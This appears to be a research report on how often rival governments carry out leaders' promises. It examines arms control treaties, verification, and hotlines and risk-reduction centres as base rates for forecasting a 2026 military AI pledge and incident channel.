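Chayes and Chayes are better known for arguing that states tend to keep their agreements. Officials have limited time, so they follow an existing rule unless they have a strong reason to reconsider it. Agreements also suit the governments that sign them, because countries and the agencies within them bargain at length over each text. Chayes and Chayes think that when states fall short, the cause is usually ambiguous wording, a lack of money or expertise, or social or economic changes that nobody controlled. They recommend clarifying the rules,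 helping states that lack the means to comply, and making each side's conduct more visible. They see little use in sanctions, which are expensive and hard to organise.

"On Compliance," a 1993 paper by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, does not claim to measure how often states comply. It treats the tendency to comply as a background assumption and says that no one can verify the general level of compliance. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that record into a percentage.

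Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is usually high but attribute this to how governments choose which treaties to sign. Governments seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect the parties to break. The paper illustrates this with an imagined school board member who counts about as many mistakes at orchestra concerts in two districts, though one has cut rehearsals by 75%. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music.

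On this view, the important feature of a treaty is its "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States can gain more by cheating on deeper treaties, so those treaties need stronger punishments. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Larger cuts need longer retaliation, and in their example even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

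The historical evidence that Downs and colleagues offer is mixed. SALT II supports their theory, since it allowed each side to increase its land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 40%, and complying took little restraint. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s also supports it. They describe that treaty as both the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most violations. One Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than announced, which is hard to blame on unclear wording or a lack of funds. But the treaties that eliminated medium-range missiles and cut long-range nuclear arsenals did not fit the theory well, because they were deep but had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues suggest that these treaties seem deep only in comparison with a Soviet system that no longer existed. That is less convincing for the medium-range missile treaty, which the two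 sides signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

The summit scores also offer some support for Downs and colleagues. Dobson writes that high G7 compliance on development came from "low-cost actions directly within leaders' control". Von Furstenberg and Daniels tried to come closer to measuring depth by comparing summit promises with economic forecasts from the same period. They found that leaders had promised more than forecasters expected to happen anyway, and that compliance was positive but low. This is roughly what Downs and colleagues would predict for ambitious promises without penalties.

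Evidence on trade treaties poses problems for both camps. Downs and colleagues note, in support of their theory, that governments strengthened enforcement as trade commitments deepened. But Poirier told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement provisions. This may be because a country can retaliate against unfair tariffs by raising its own, even if the treaty sets no penalty.

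If Downs and colleagues are even partly right, a high compliance rate for modest commitments is little evidence that rivals would comply with a strict limit on a technology they both want.

### Which rates can inform forecasts about rivals

The G7 averages are a poor guide, because G7 members are allies and few of their promises involve restraint towards each other. The G20's 54% for full compliance is a somewhat better guide, because the G20 includes rival powers. In Kirton and Rapson's data, which run to 2018 and give half marks for work in progress, the United States averaged 74%, China 71% and Russia 65%, so these countries do act on some of what they promise there. But if one of them neglects a promise on taxation or employment, the others don't lose a military advantage. The G20 researchers have scored only one commitment on regional security, and members averaged 48% on it.

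The 54% rate is best seen as a rough upper limit on the chance that a statement of intent between rivals leads to checkable action. It is the rate at which one government acts, and most agreements between rivals need both to act. The limit is a judgement, since nobody has tested how well G20 scores apply to promises between two rivals.

Governments may carry out signed texts more often. Leeds's 75% is the more natural comparison for these texts, but it comes from states that had promised to cooperate in war, and rivals have less reason to want each other to succeed. The estimate should probably also be lower when the balance of power has changed a good deal since the signing. Hoffman and colleagues' results can't supply a base rate because they measure what treaties achieved, not how often governments kept them.

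None of these researchers tried to count rivals' promises to each other about technology. Datasets of arms control agreements come closer to such a count, because many of the governments in them were preparing for war with each other when they signed.

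## Agreements to limit or destroy weapons

Of the 48 arms control agreements counted in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, a master's thesis by Budlong (2021), 29 (60%) entered into force. The thesis is based on a list in Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, which covers agreements that states have proposed since 1945, including those that never took effect, and gives the dates of signature and any entry into force.

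That figure is only a rough guide to what rivals do. The 29 include the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, and Mongolia's status as a nuclear-weapon-free zone, which involves a single country. They also include the treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, the companion to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, although it took 14 years to enter into force. Budlong appears to be mistaken in listing the test ban talks between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union as taking effect in 1997. Those talks ended in 1980 without a treaty, and the worldwide test ban of 1996 is still not in force. Without that entry, the share is 58%.

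Entry into force is also a poor guide to conduct. SALT II is one example, and another is the missile treaty that Russia broke after it had been in force for decades. Budlong measures how long agreements lasted and warns that this does not show whether states complied. Verification provisions are more useful to a forecaster interested in verifiable action. Of the 29 agreements that took effect, 17 had no such provisions, so only 12 of the 48, a quarter, both took effect and included an agreed way of checking compliance.

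Budlong also found that agreements without verification tended to last longer. This is weak evidence against inspections, because the long-lived agreements include the export groups, whose members mostly want the same thing, and because Budlong counts a treaty as still in force if it was replaced by a later one. Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, studied 42 successful and failed negotiations between 1945 and 2010 and tended toward the opposite conclusion, finding that agreements lasted longer when they combined a wide range of terms, including confidence-building measures.

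In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman goes back much further and identifies about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or fewer than one a year. Vaynman uses the book's Adversarial Agreements Dataset to help explain when adversaries sign an agreement and how much monitoring they accept, but not to measure how many agreements governments carried out. The dataset covers only written agreements, so it probably leaves out the parallel speeches of 1991 that led to some of the largest nuclear cuts in history.

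### Sixteen promises between leaders

The table below applies the four tests to the central promise in each of 16 agreements. Scores come in pairs, the first for two years after the promise and the second for five. Y means yes, N means no, E means too early, and a dash means not applicable. A question mark means a coder could easily defend a different score. "Text" means a signed text, and "statement" means a statement of intent.

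| Promise | Form | Follow-up | Instrument | Action | Verification | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972): freeze missile launchers for five years | Text | – | Y, Y | Y, Y | Y, Y | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty (1972): limit missile defences | Text | – | Y, Y | Y, Y | Y, Y | US withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II (1979): cap multiple-warhead missiles | Text | – | N, N | Y?, Y? | Y?, Y? | Restraint ended in 1986 |
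| INF Treaty (1987): destroy intermediate-range missiles | Text | – | Y, Y | E, Y | Y, Y | Done by 1991; treaty ended in 2019 |
| India–Pakistan (1988): do not attack nuclear sites | Text | – | N, Y | E, Y | E, Y | Still in effect |
| US–Soviet chemical weapons agreement (1990): destroy most stocks | Text | – | N, N | E, N | N, N | Done decades later under another treaty |
| Argentina–Brazil (1990): inspect each other's nuclear material | Statement | – | Y, Y | Y, Y | Y, Y | Still in effect |
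| START I (1991): cut long-range nuclear forces | Text | – | N, Y | E, E | N, Y | Done by 2001; expired in 2009 |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (1991–92): withdraw short-range nuclear weapons | Statement? | – | – | Y, Y | N, N | Dispute over destruction |
| START II (1993): cut further, ban multiple-warhead land missiles | Text | – | N, N | E, E | N, N | Never in force |
| US–Russia detargeting (1994) | Statement | – | – | Y?, Y? | N, N | Nobody outside can tell |
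| START III framework (1997): negotiate still deeper cuts | Statement | N, Y? | N, N | E, E | N, N | No treaty |
| US–China detargeting (1998) | Statement | – | – | Y?, Y? | N, N | Nobody outside can tell |
| Plutonium disposition (2000): dispose of 34 tonnes each | Text | – | N, N | E, E | N, N | Russia suspended it in 2016 |
| New START (2010): cut long-range nuclear forces | Text | – | Y, Y | E, E | Y, Y | Done by 2018; expired in 2026 |
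| Singapore statement (2018): work towards a North Korea without nuclear weapons | Statement | Y, Y | N, N | N, N | N, N | Talks stopped in 2019 |

The last column shows final outcomes because weapons agreements often set deadlines more than five years away. At the five-year mark, four of the ten signed texts had no score for action. Governments had acted on five of the other six, but that rate overstates their record because START II and the plutonium agreement failed later. Going by final outcomes, governments carried out seven of the ten signed texts, all of which had an agreed or obvious way of checking compliance. If SALT II counts as a failure, they carried out six.

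The record for statements of intent is much less certain. Governments carried out four of the six if both detargeting pledges count as kept, and two if neither does. Only the Argentine–Brazilian statement had agreed checks.

These cases are too few and too closely linked to treat as a random sample. The United States took part in 14 of the 16, and the Soviet Union or Russia in 12. START III failed partly because START II did. The list also consists of well-known agreements and omits some successes. For instance, under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, states removed or destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of heavy equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025).

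Some of the promises were also easy to keep. SALT I froze the number of launchers but left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile. The Congressional Research Service notes that Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to significantly change its planned nuclear forces, which is what Downs and colleagues would expect.

### Where the scores could change

SALT II's score for action depends on which limit is used. The table uses the caps on missiles with multiple warheads, which both sides stayed within until late 1986, when the United States deliberately exceeded one of them. But the treaty also required a cut to 2,250 launchers and bombers by January 1981. The Soviet Union, which had about 2,500, never made this reduction because the treaty was not in force. The United States also complained that the Soviet Union was encrypting data from missile tests, which made verification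 harder.

The chemical weapons agreement is a clearer failure. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in June 1990 and promised to begin destroying their stocks by the end of 1992, but it never entered into force. Russia lacked the money and plants to destroy its stocks, and began large-scale destruction only in 2002. Both countries eventually destroyed their declared stocks under the worldwide Chemical Weapons Convention, Russia by 2017 and the United States by 2023. A 1990 forecast that they would do so would have been wrong with a ten-year deadline but right with a 35-year one.

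The plutonium agreement counts as one made by leaders because Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin jointly announced it in June 2000, although Vice President Al Gore signed it for the United States. Disposal was supposed to begin by 2007, but the two governments renegotiated the terms and the agreement took effect only in 2011. Russia suspended it in 2016. By then the United States had spent billions of dollars on a plant to turn its share of the plutonium into reactor fuel, and it abandoned the plant in 2018.

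India and Pakistan's promise not to attack each other's nuclear sites has lasted much better. Their foreign secretaries signed it on 31 December 1988 in the presence of both prime ministers, Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto. Since 1992 the two governments have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January, even in years when they were barely speaking. There are no inspections, but the promise counts as verifiable under the rule for acts that both sides necessarily witness, because the country under attack would notice. Each side can keep the promise by doing nothing, and radiation from an attack on a reactor could spread across the shared border into the attacker's own country.

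Argentina and Brazil may not belong in the main count, because their rivalry may have ended before they made their agreement. They had competed in nuclear technology for decades, but civilians had replaced both military governments by 1985, and each country's president had since toured the other's once-secret uranium enrichment plant. In November 1990 the two presidents announced a joint system for accounting for nuclear material, and by 1992 each country's inspectors were checking the other's plants. If this is counted as a near-class case instead, the table contains no statement of intent that led to verified action.

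Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un signed the Singapore statement in June 2018. It barely meets the rule that a promise must name something visible, because in it North Korea committed itself to "work toward" complete denuclearization. The promised negotiations took place, including a second summit in Hanoi in February 2019, but stopped in October 2019. North Korea kept producing nuclear material throughout, so the statement is rated "no" for action.

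### INF: destruction under inspection, then collapse

Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. Each country promised to destroy all its ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and never to have such missiles again. Both countries destroyed their missiles, but Russia eventually broke the promise not to have them again.

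Verification was among the last things the negotiators settled. When Reagan met his advisers in a Miami hotel room in September 1987, how to ensure compliance topped their list of unresolved issues, according to Vaynman. The superpowers eventually agreed to the most intrusive system they had yet accepted. The two sides exchanged data, and inspectors visited sites to check it. Inspectors then watched crews blow up, burn or crush the missiles, and returned to make sure that the bases had closed. They could also inspect listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first.

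American inspectors also lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and checked what came through the gate. The factory had made the SS-20, the main Soviet missile that the treaty banned, and was still making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. Satellite images could not reliably show which of the two was inside a closed canister. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a plant in Utah.

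By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, or 2,692 in all. (The Congressional Research Service gives the Soviet figure as about 1,750, which doesn't match the usual total.) The treaty allowed both sides to keep and reuse the warheads and guidance systems.

The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect ended in May 2001, thirteen years after the treaty entered into force. After that, each side depended on its own intelligence. In 2014 the United States announced that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. The treaty allowed missiles meant for ships or aircraft to be tested from a fixed launcher at ranges over 500 kilometres. American officials later said they thought Russia had tested the 9M729 at long range from a fixed launcher, then at shorter range from a mobile one, and so developed a mobile missile with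 a banned range without testing it openly.

Russia at first denied that the missile existed, then denied that its range broke the treaty. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles. The treaty's commission for such disputes met in 2016 and 2017 but settled nothing. According to American officials, Russia began deploying the missile in late 2016. The treaty ended when the United States withdrew in August 2019.

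Inspections might have made the violation harder to hide, but they would not have removed Russia's motive. As early as 2007, Russian officials had hinted at leaving the treaty. They objected to American missile defences in Europe, and outside analysts thought they were also worried about missiles in China and other neighbouring countries, which the treaty did not limit.

### 1991–92: large cuts without verification

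On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads. He also said it would remove tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those for use on or near a battlefield, from its ships and attack submarines. Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar pledges eight days later. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended Gorbachev's pledges for Russia. The American, Soviet and Russian pledges became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

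Speed was the main reason for avoiding a treaty. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and thousands of small nuclear weapons were in republics that would soon be independent countries. A treaty would have taken years to negotiate and ratify. Without one, the last Soviet tactical weapons left Ukraine in May 1992, and in July Bush announced that the American withdrawal was complete.

This report counts the withdrawals as carried out because there is good evidence for most of them. By then, commanders on both sides had fairly little use for many of the weapons, so neither government gave up much that it still wanted. American artillery shells with a range of a few dozen kilometres, for example, had been meant for a war in central Germany, which the Soviet army was already leaving.

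The promises to destroy weapons are much harder to assess. The two sides never exchanged an agreed count of their starting stockpiles, and inspectors never visited the storage sites or dismantling plants. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 range from about 15,000 warheads to nearly 22,000. The gap between those figures is several times larger than the tactical stockpile Russia is thought to have today. Without an agreed starting count, nobody could settle whether Russia had met its commitments on ground-based weapons. In 2004 a senior State Department official said that it had not entirely done so. Russia replied that it had nearly finished and that the pledges were in any case political, not legal.

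The initiatives don't fit neatly into either form of promise, because they were as specific as a treaty but the two sides signed nothing together. The table counts them as statements. Without them, the detargeting pledges and the Argentine–Brazilian case would be the only statements that arguably led to action. The initiatives are also a poor model for most summit announcements, because each president announced orders to his own armed forces and could carry them out without the other side's help, a new law or a negotiated text.

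### START II: two approvals and no treaty

Bush and Yeltsin signed START II on 3 January 1993. It would have limited each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Many strategists considered those missiles especially dangerous in a crisis, because one incoming warhead could destroy ten, which gave each side a reason to fire first. Russia would have scrapped its SS-18s, which the United States had wanted to eliminate for years, and American inspectors could have watched workers pour concrete into the silos.

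START II could not take effect until START I did, and START I depended on Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus giving up the Soviet weapons on their territory. START I took effect in December 1994. The US Senate then delayed its vote on START II because of an unrelated dispute over the future of the government's arms control agency, and approved the treaty in January 1996 by 87 votes to 4. A forecaster taking the inside view that month could reasonably have been confident that it would take effect, since both presidents supported it and the Senate had approved it overwhelmingly.

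The Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, was less keen. The missiles due for scrapping carried so many of Russia's warheads that the country would have fallen well below the limit unless it built hundreds of new single-warhead missiles. In March 1997 Clinton and Yeltsin tried to ease this problem by agreeing on a framework for START III, which set a lower limit of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads. Later that year the two governments agreed to extend START II's deadline from 2003 to 2007. But the START III negotiations could formally begin only after START II took effect. The Duma postponed its debate again after American and British air strikes on Iraq in December 1998, and NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia the following spring caused further delay.

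Putin finally won the Duma's approval for START II in April 2000. The US Senate had already approved the treaty, but under the Russian law it could not take effect until the United States had also ratified several 1997 agreements related to the ABM Treaty. Clinton never sent those agreements to the Senate because he expected it to reject them. George W. Bush then withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II.

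The United States later did much of what START II would have required, for its own reasons. It retired its ten-warhead MX missiles by 2005 and reduced its remaining land-based missiles to one warhead each by 2014. Russia kept its multiple-warhead missiles and developed new ones. Both countries did reduce their warhead totals under the Moscow Treaty, which Bush and Putin signed in 2002. That treaty was far simpler than START II, with one numerical limit, no agreed definition of what counted towards it and no verification of its own.

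### Detargeting: a change that takes seconds to undo

In January 1994 Clinton and Yeltsin announced in Moscow that by the end of May neither country would aim its long-range nuclear missiles at the other. Clinton and Jiang Zemin made a similar announcement in Beijing in June 1998. In speeches, Clinton often told Americans that no Russian missiles were pointed at their children.

A missile's target is a set of data in a computer. Under the 1994 agreement, the United States aimed its land-based missiles at the open ocean, so that one launched by accident would land harmlessly. The wartime targets stayed in memory, and a crew could restore them in seconds. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and leading expert on nuclear command, argued that Russian commanders could restore theirs just as quickly. He also thought that a Russian missile launched by accident might return to its wartime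 target automatically, in which case the agreement would not have protected Americans even from an accidental launch.

No inspector could have usefully checked the promise. A missile looks the same whatever its computer contains, and reading the computer would reveal secrets about targets and guidance that neither side would share. Even an honest demonstration would prove only where the missile was aimed at that moment. The promise may have required very little of China, because analysts believed it kept most of its warheads separate from its missiles in peacetime.

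The promise still qualifies for the count because changing a target is a specific act that launch crews can observe. It is scored as carried out based on the governments' own statements and the lack of evidence against them. A coder who required independent evidence would score it as not carried out. In its 2010 review of nuclear policy, the Obama administration said the United States would ask Russia to confirm that it was still following the practice, so apparently even the United States wasn't sure.

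Detargeting is the closest match in the table to the 2026 human-control pledge. Both concern what happens inside a military command system, both are easy to announce, and either side could reverse its position without the other noticing. The AI pledge is harder to score because officials have not described what either military would change.

### What replaced New START

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague in April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and both made the required cuts by the February 2018 deadline. By about 2019 they had exchanged more than 19,700 notifications about their forces, and each had used its full allowance of inspections every year.

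Verification of New START broke down before the treaty's limits did. The United States and Russia paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation and stopped sending data, but his government said it would stay within the limits. American intelligence concluded that Russia had not exceeded them by the end of 2023, though officials said they were less confident without inspections. A coder scoring the treaty in 2024 would therefore have entered yes for action and no for verification.

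New START allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two countries used in 2021. The treaty expired in February 2026. Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms control podcast. Under the deal, the two countries would avoid drastic steps for six months while they talked about a new agreement.

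If that deal existed, the talks did not follow. In August, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, reported that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's limits and that Washington had declined, saying it wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that the two countries were not discussing the subject. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. No treaty now limits how many long-range weapons either side may deploy. DeCamp goes slightly too far in writing that the two countries have no nuclear arms control treaties left, because the 1974 limit on underground tests still applies.

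The reported handshake deal stays out of the main count because neither government is known to have confirmed it in its own name. In the latest development, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. As reported, the three leaders' statement is vaguer than the handshake deal and would not enter the count even if all three governments confirmed it, because it names no limit, no date for talks and nothing else an outsider could later check.

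## Hotlines, warning centres and regular talks

Promises to open a communication channel have a better record than promises to cut weapons. Of the six channels examined here, five opened, usually about seven months after the first promise. But a channel that opens may still be of little use. The American line to China's military, for example, works on ordinary days but has repeatedly gone unanswered in a crisis. A forecast for the AI incident channel therefore needs separate estimates of whether it will exist, whether it will carry routine messages, and whether anyone will answer it in an emergency.

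### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took many hours to arrive. In Geneva on 20 June 1963, American and Soviet diplomats signed an agreement to set up a direct link, which was working by 30 August, ten weeks later. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) reserved the link for use in "time of emergency", and each government handled the arrangements on its own territory, according to FAS.

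The hotline carried text rather than speech, which gave leaders time to think and translators time to translate accurately. Military operators and translators staffed the American end in the Pentagon day and night. The two sides tested the link every hour, often by sending passages of literature.

Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, first made serious use of the hotline in June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson used it to explain that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

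The hotline is a near-class case because diplomats rather than leaders signed the agreement. Kennedy (1963) welcomed it in a statement the same day, but Khrushchev's personal approval is less well documented. Soviet diplomats are very unlikely to have signed without his approval, so a coder could reasonably include the hotline in the main count.

### Rules for ships that meet at sea

By the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships were regularly harassing each other, and some collided. The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 barred mock attacks and required ships operating close together to signal what they were about to do. The US Navy Secretary, John Warner, and the head of the Soviet navy, Sergei Gorshkov, signed it during a summit in Moscow. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev endorsed it in their joint communiqué, so it belongs in the main count.

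The agreement took effect immediately and needed no new equipment. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from the two navies met every year to review them. Dangerous incidents became less common, and the rival fleets got through the 1973 Arab–Israeli war without a serious collision, although they were crowded together in the Mediterranean. Compliance was imperfect, as in 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

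The United States had less success with China. Their maritime agreement of January 1998 only arranged meetings about safety and did not cover communication in a crisis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*. Randy Schriver, a former American official, argued that China was more interested in stopping American surveillance near its coast than in making it safer. If so, better rules for ships could not settle the two governments' disagreement about whether the surveillance should happen at all.

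### Why one warning centre opened and another did not

Two later projects took nearly the same time to go from a summit to a signature. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev took up the idea of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Geneva in November 1985, and their governments signed an agreement 22 months later. In September 1998, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced a plan to share warnings of missile launches, and Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed the agreement for a Joint Data Exchange Center 21 months later. The Risk Reduction Centers began work on 1 April 1988, less than seven months after the signing, but the Data Exchange Center never opened.

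At Geneva, the leaders agreed only to explore the idea of risk reduction centres, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1987). Experts met informally in 1986, and formal negotiations began in January 1987. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had wanted centres that could help manage a crisis and host discussions of nuclear doctrine. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports from declassified CIA documents that the Soviet delegation insisted on a narrower, nuclear role. The centres ended up as a secure link for sending notifications that other agreements required.

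Negotiators also dropped the idea of having Americans and Soviets work side by side. This was impractical because the centres would contain sensitive military communications equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord*. Instead, each government would run a centre in its own capital, "staffing its center as it deems appropriate" (Reagan Library, 1988). The United States put its centre in the State Department, and the Soviet Union put its centre in the Defence Ministry. Neither had to send equipment to the other country or agree on who would pay for a shared building.

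The centres were busy almost immediately, because the INF Treaty, which entered into force on 1 June 1988, required constant notices about missiles and inspections. The first Soviet notification arrived on 2 June. By the end of the year the centres had exchanged 1,800 messages, nearly all about that treaty, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012).

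The Data Exchange Center was more ambitious. Russian and American officers would have worked together in Moscow, sharing early-warning data so that neither side mistook a harmless launch for an attack. Clinton and Putin signed the agreement, printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000). A side statement on the same day, the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Funding Procedures* (2000), made each government's spending depend on available funds.

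Talks then stalled over taxes and liability. The United States wanted Russia to exempt American equipment brought in for the project from tax and to accept liability for the construction. Fox News reported that Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, said testing could begin at the end of 2002 if the two sides settled these matters within two months. American officials worried about setting a precedent for other projects in Russia. Lawyers were still discussing liability in Moscow in June 2008, according to a leaked State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008). Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev promised again in 2009 to open the centre, but it still did not open.

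The project had gone further legally than many failed agreements. According to the cable, the memorandum entered into force in 2000, so it passes the instrument test, though it fails the action test.

A temporary centre helps to narrow down the cause. From 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000, 18 Russian military personnel worked with Americans at a base in Colorado, in case the change of date caused false warnings in computer systems. The arrangement worked well for both sides, according to the Clinton Library's *Joint Data Exchange Center and Shared Early Warnings*. The two militaries could evidently work together and share some warning data. But this centre was on American soil, where Russian taxes did not apply, and the change of date set a deadline that neither government could move.

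The permanent centre had no comparable deadline, and no treaty depended on it. The Risk Reduction Centers already carried advance notice of some missile launches, which left less for the permanent centre to do. Taxes and liability were probably the immediate obstacle, but two governments that badly wanted the centre could have settled those issues in less than eight years, so the delay also reflected their priorities.

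### Routine messages and emergency messages

The staff of the Risk Reduction Centers test the line every two hours. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that this constant practice makes it more likely that someone will pick up a message and pass it to the right agencies quickly. Their account is not neutral, since Rose Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, which relied on the centres. They also concede that there is little public evidence that the centres prevented a nuclear crisis.

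Two events do show how a centre can help. On 11 September 2001 the United States raised the alert level of its forces while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the Deputy Secretary of State, sent a message through the centres saying that the alert was not directed at Russia. In January 1995 Russia's early-warning system detected a Norwegian research rocket, and Yeltsin put nuclear forces on high alert. Norway had told the Russian Foreign Ministry about the launch beforehand, but the notice never reached the officers watching the radar. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it would have reached them if it had gone through the Russian centre. That seems plausible, though nobody knows why the notice didn't get through.

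The link also stayed in use after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2022 the United States sent Russia 1,182 notifications under New START and received 891. After Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, technicians on both sides kept exchanging test messages, and the two governments continued to announce ballistic missile launches.

Obama and Putin added cyber incidents to the system in June 2013. They agreed to exchange warnings through the centres and to set up a secure phone line between the White House's cybersecurity coordinator and a senior official of Russia's Security Council. Notifications began that year. On 31 October 2016 the White House used the new arrangement to warn Russia against interfering in the American presidential election. But between 2017 and 2022 the American centre handled only 26 cyber notifications, including those exchanged with other European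 countries, compared with nearly 13,000 under New START. The cyber channel was easy to set up because most of the equipment and staff were already in place, but the staff have had far less practice with it.

### When China does not answer

In October 1997 Clinton announced, beside Jiang Zemin, that "we will connect a presidential hotline", according to a transcript from the USC US-China Institute. The two governments signed an agreement when Secretary of State Madeleine Albright visited China the following spring, and the presidents first used the line on 25 May 1998, according to China's Foreign Ministry. The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton to China* reported that they spoke for 40 minutes about South Asia, where India had just tested nuclear weapons.

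The line worked less well when the crisis was between the two countries themselves. On 7 May 1999, American aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. Clinton tried to call Jiang, who did not take the call. Clinton's spokesman, Joe Lockhart, told reporters that the conversation would happen when Jiang was ready, according to a transcript from the American Presidency Project. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000) dates their conversation to 14 May, a week after the bombing. An American official called Jiang's delay "inexplicable" in testimony later that month, published as the USC US-China Institute's *The Effects on US-China Relations of the Accidental Bombing* (1999).

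After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, officials in Beijing would not answer or return calls from the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, even though he was a retired admiral who had cultivated contacts in the Chinese military.

The Pentagon formally proposed a hotline between the two defence ministries in February 2004, but the Chinese military gave no positive signal until June 2007. Talks sped up after George W. Bush raised the matter with Hu Jintao that September, according to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. In November, China's defence minister said the two leaders had agreed to the hotline in principle, according to another transcript from the USC US-China Institute. Officials signed an agreement in February 2008, and US Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call in April, as reported in DVIDS's *Gates Tests Phone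 Connection with China* (2008). The call came about seven months after the leaders' agreement and more than four years after the American proposal.

The defence line is less direct than its name suggests. One side sends a request for a call or video conference, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond. David Sedney, who negotiated the arrangement for the Pentagon, said that Chinese staff picked up test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. If the subject was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders, and nothing happened. His account is in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), which also describes several failed attempts:

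- In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. "No one answered. It just rang," said Kristen Gunness, who was advising the head of the US Navy at the time. Officials eventually talked about 24 hours later. (Gates said that he had not used the defence line himself.)
- In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call, but his Chinese counterpart declined. China's Defence Ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere".

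In May 2021, Pentagon officials said that US defence secretary Lloyd Austin's office had tried three times to reach China's top military officer. The state-run Global Times replied that China had offered a conversation with its defence minister instead, according to The San Juan Daily Star. The dispute seems to have been more about rank than about whether to talk.

Beijing often refuses American calls during crises, though not quite as consistently as Chen (2023) writes in *A Crisis in Communication*. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reached his Chinese counterpart and assured him that the United States was not about to attack. Most accounts of failed calls come from American officials, who have little reason to publicize a call that went smoothly, so the public record may overstate how often Beijing refuses.

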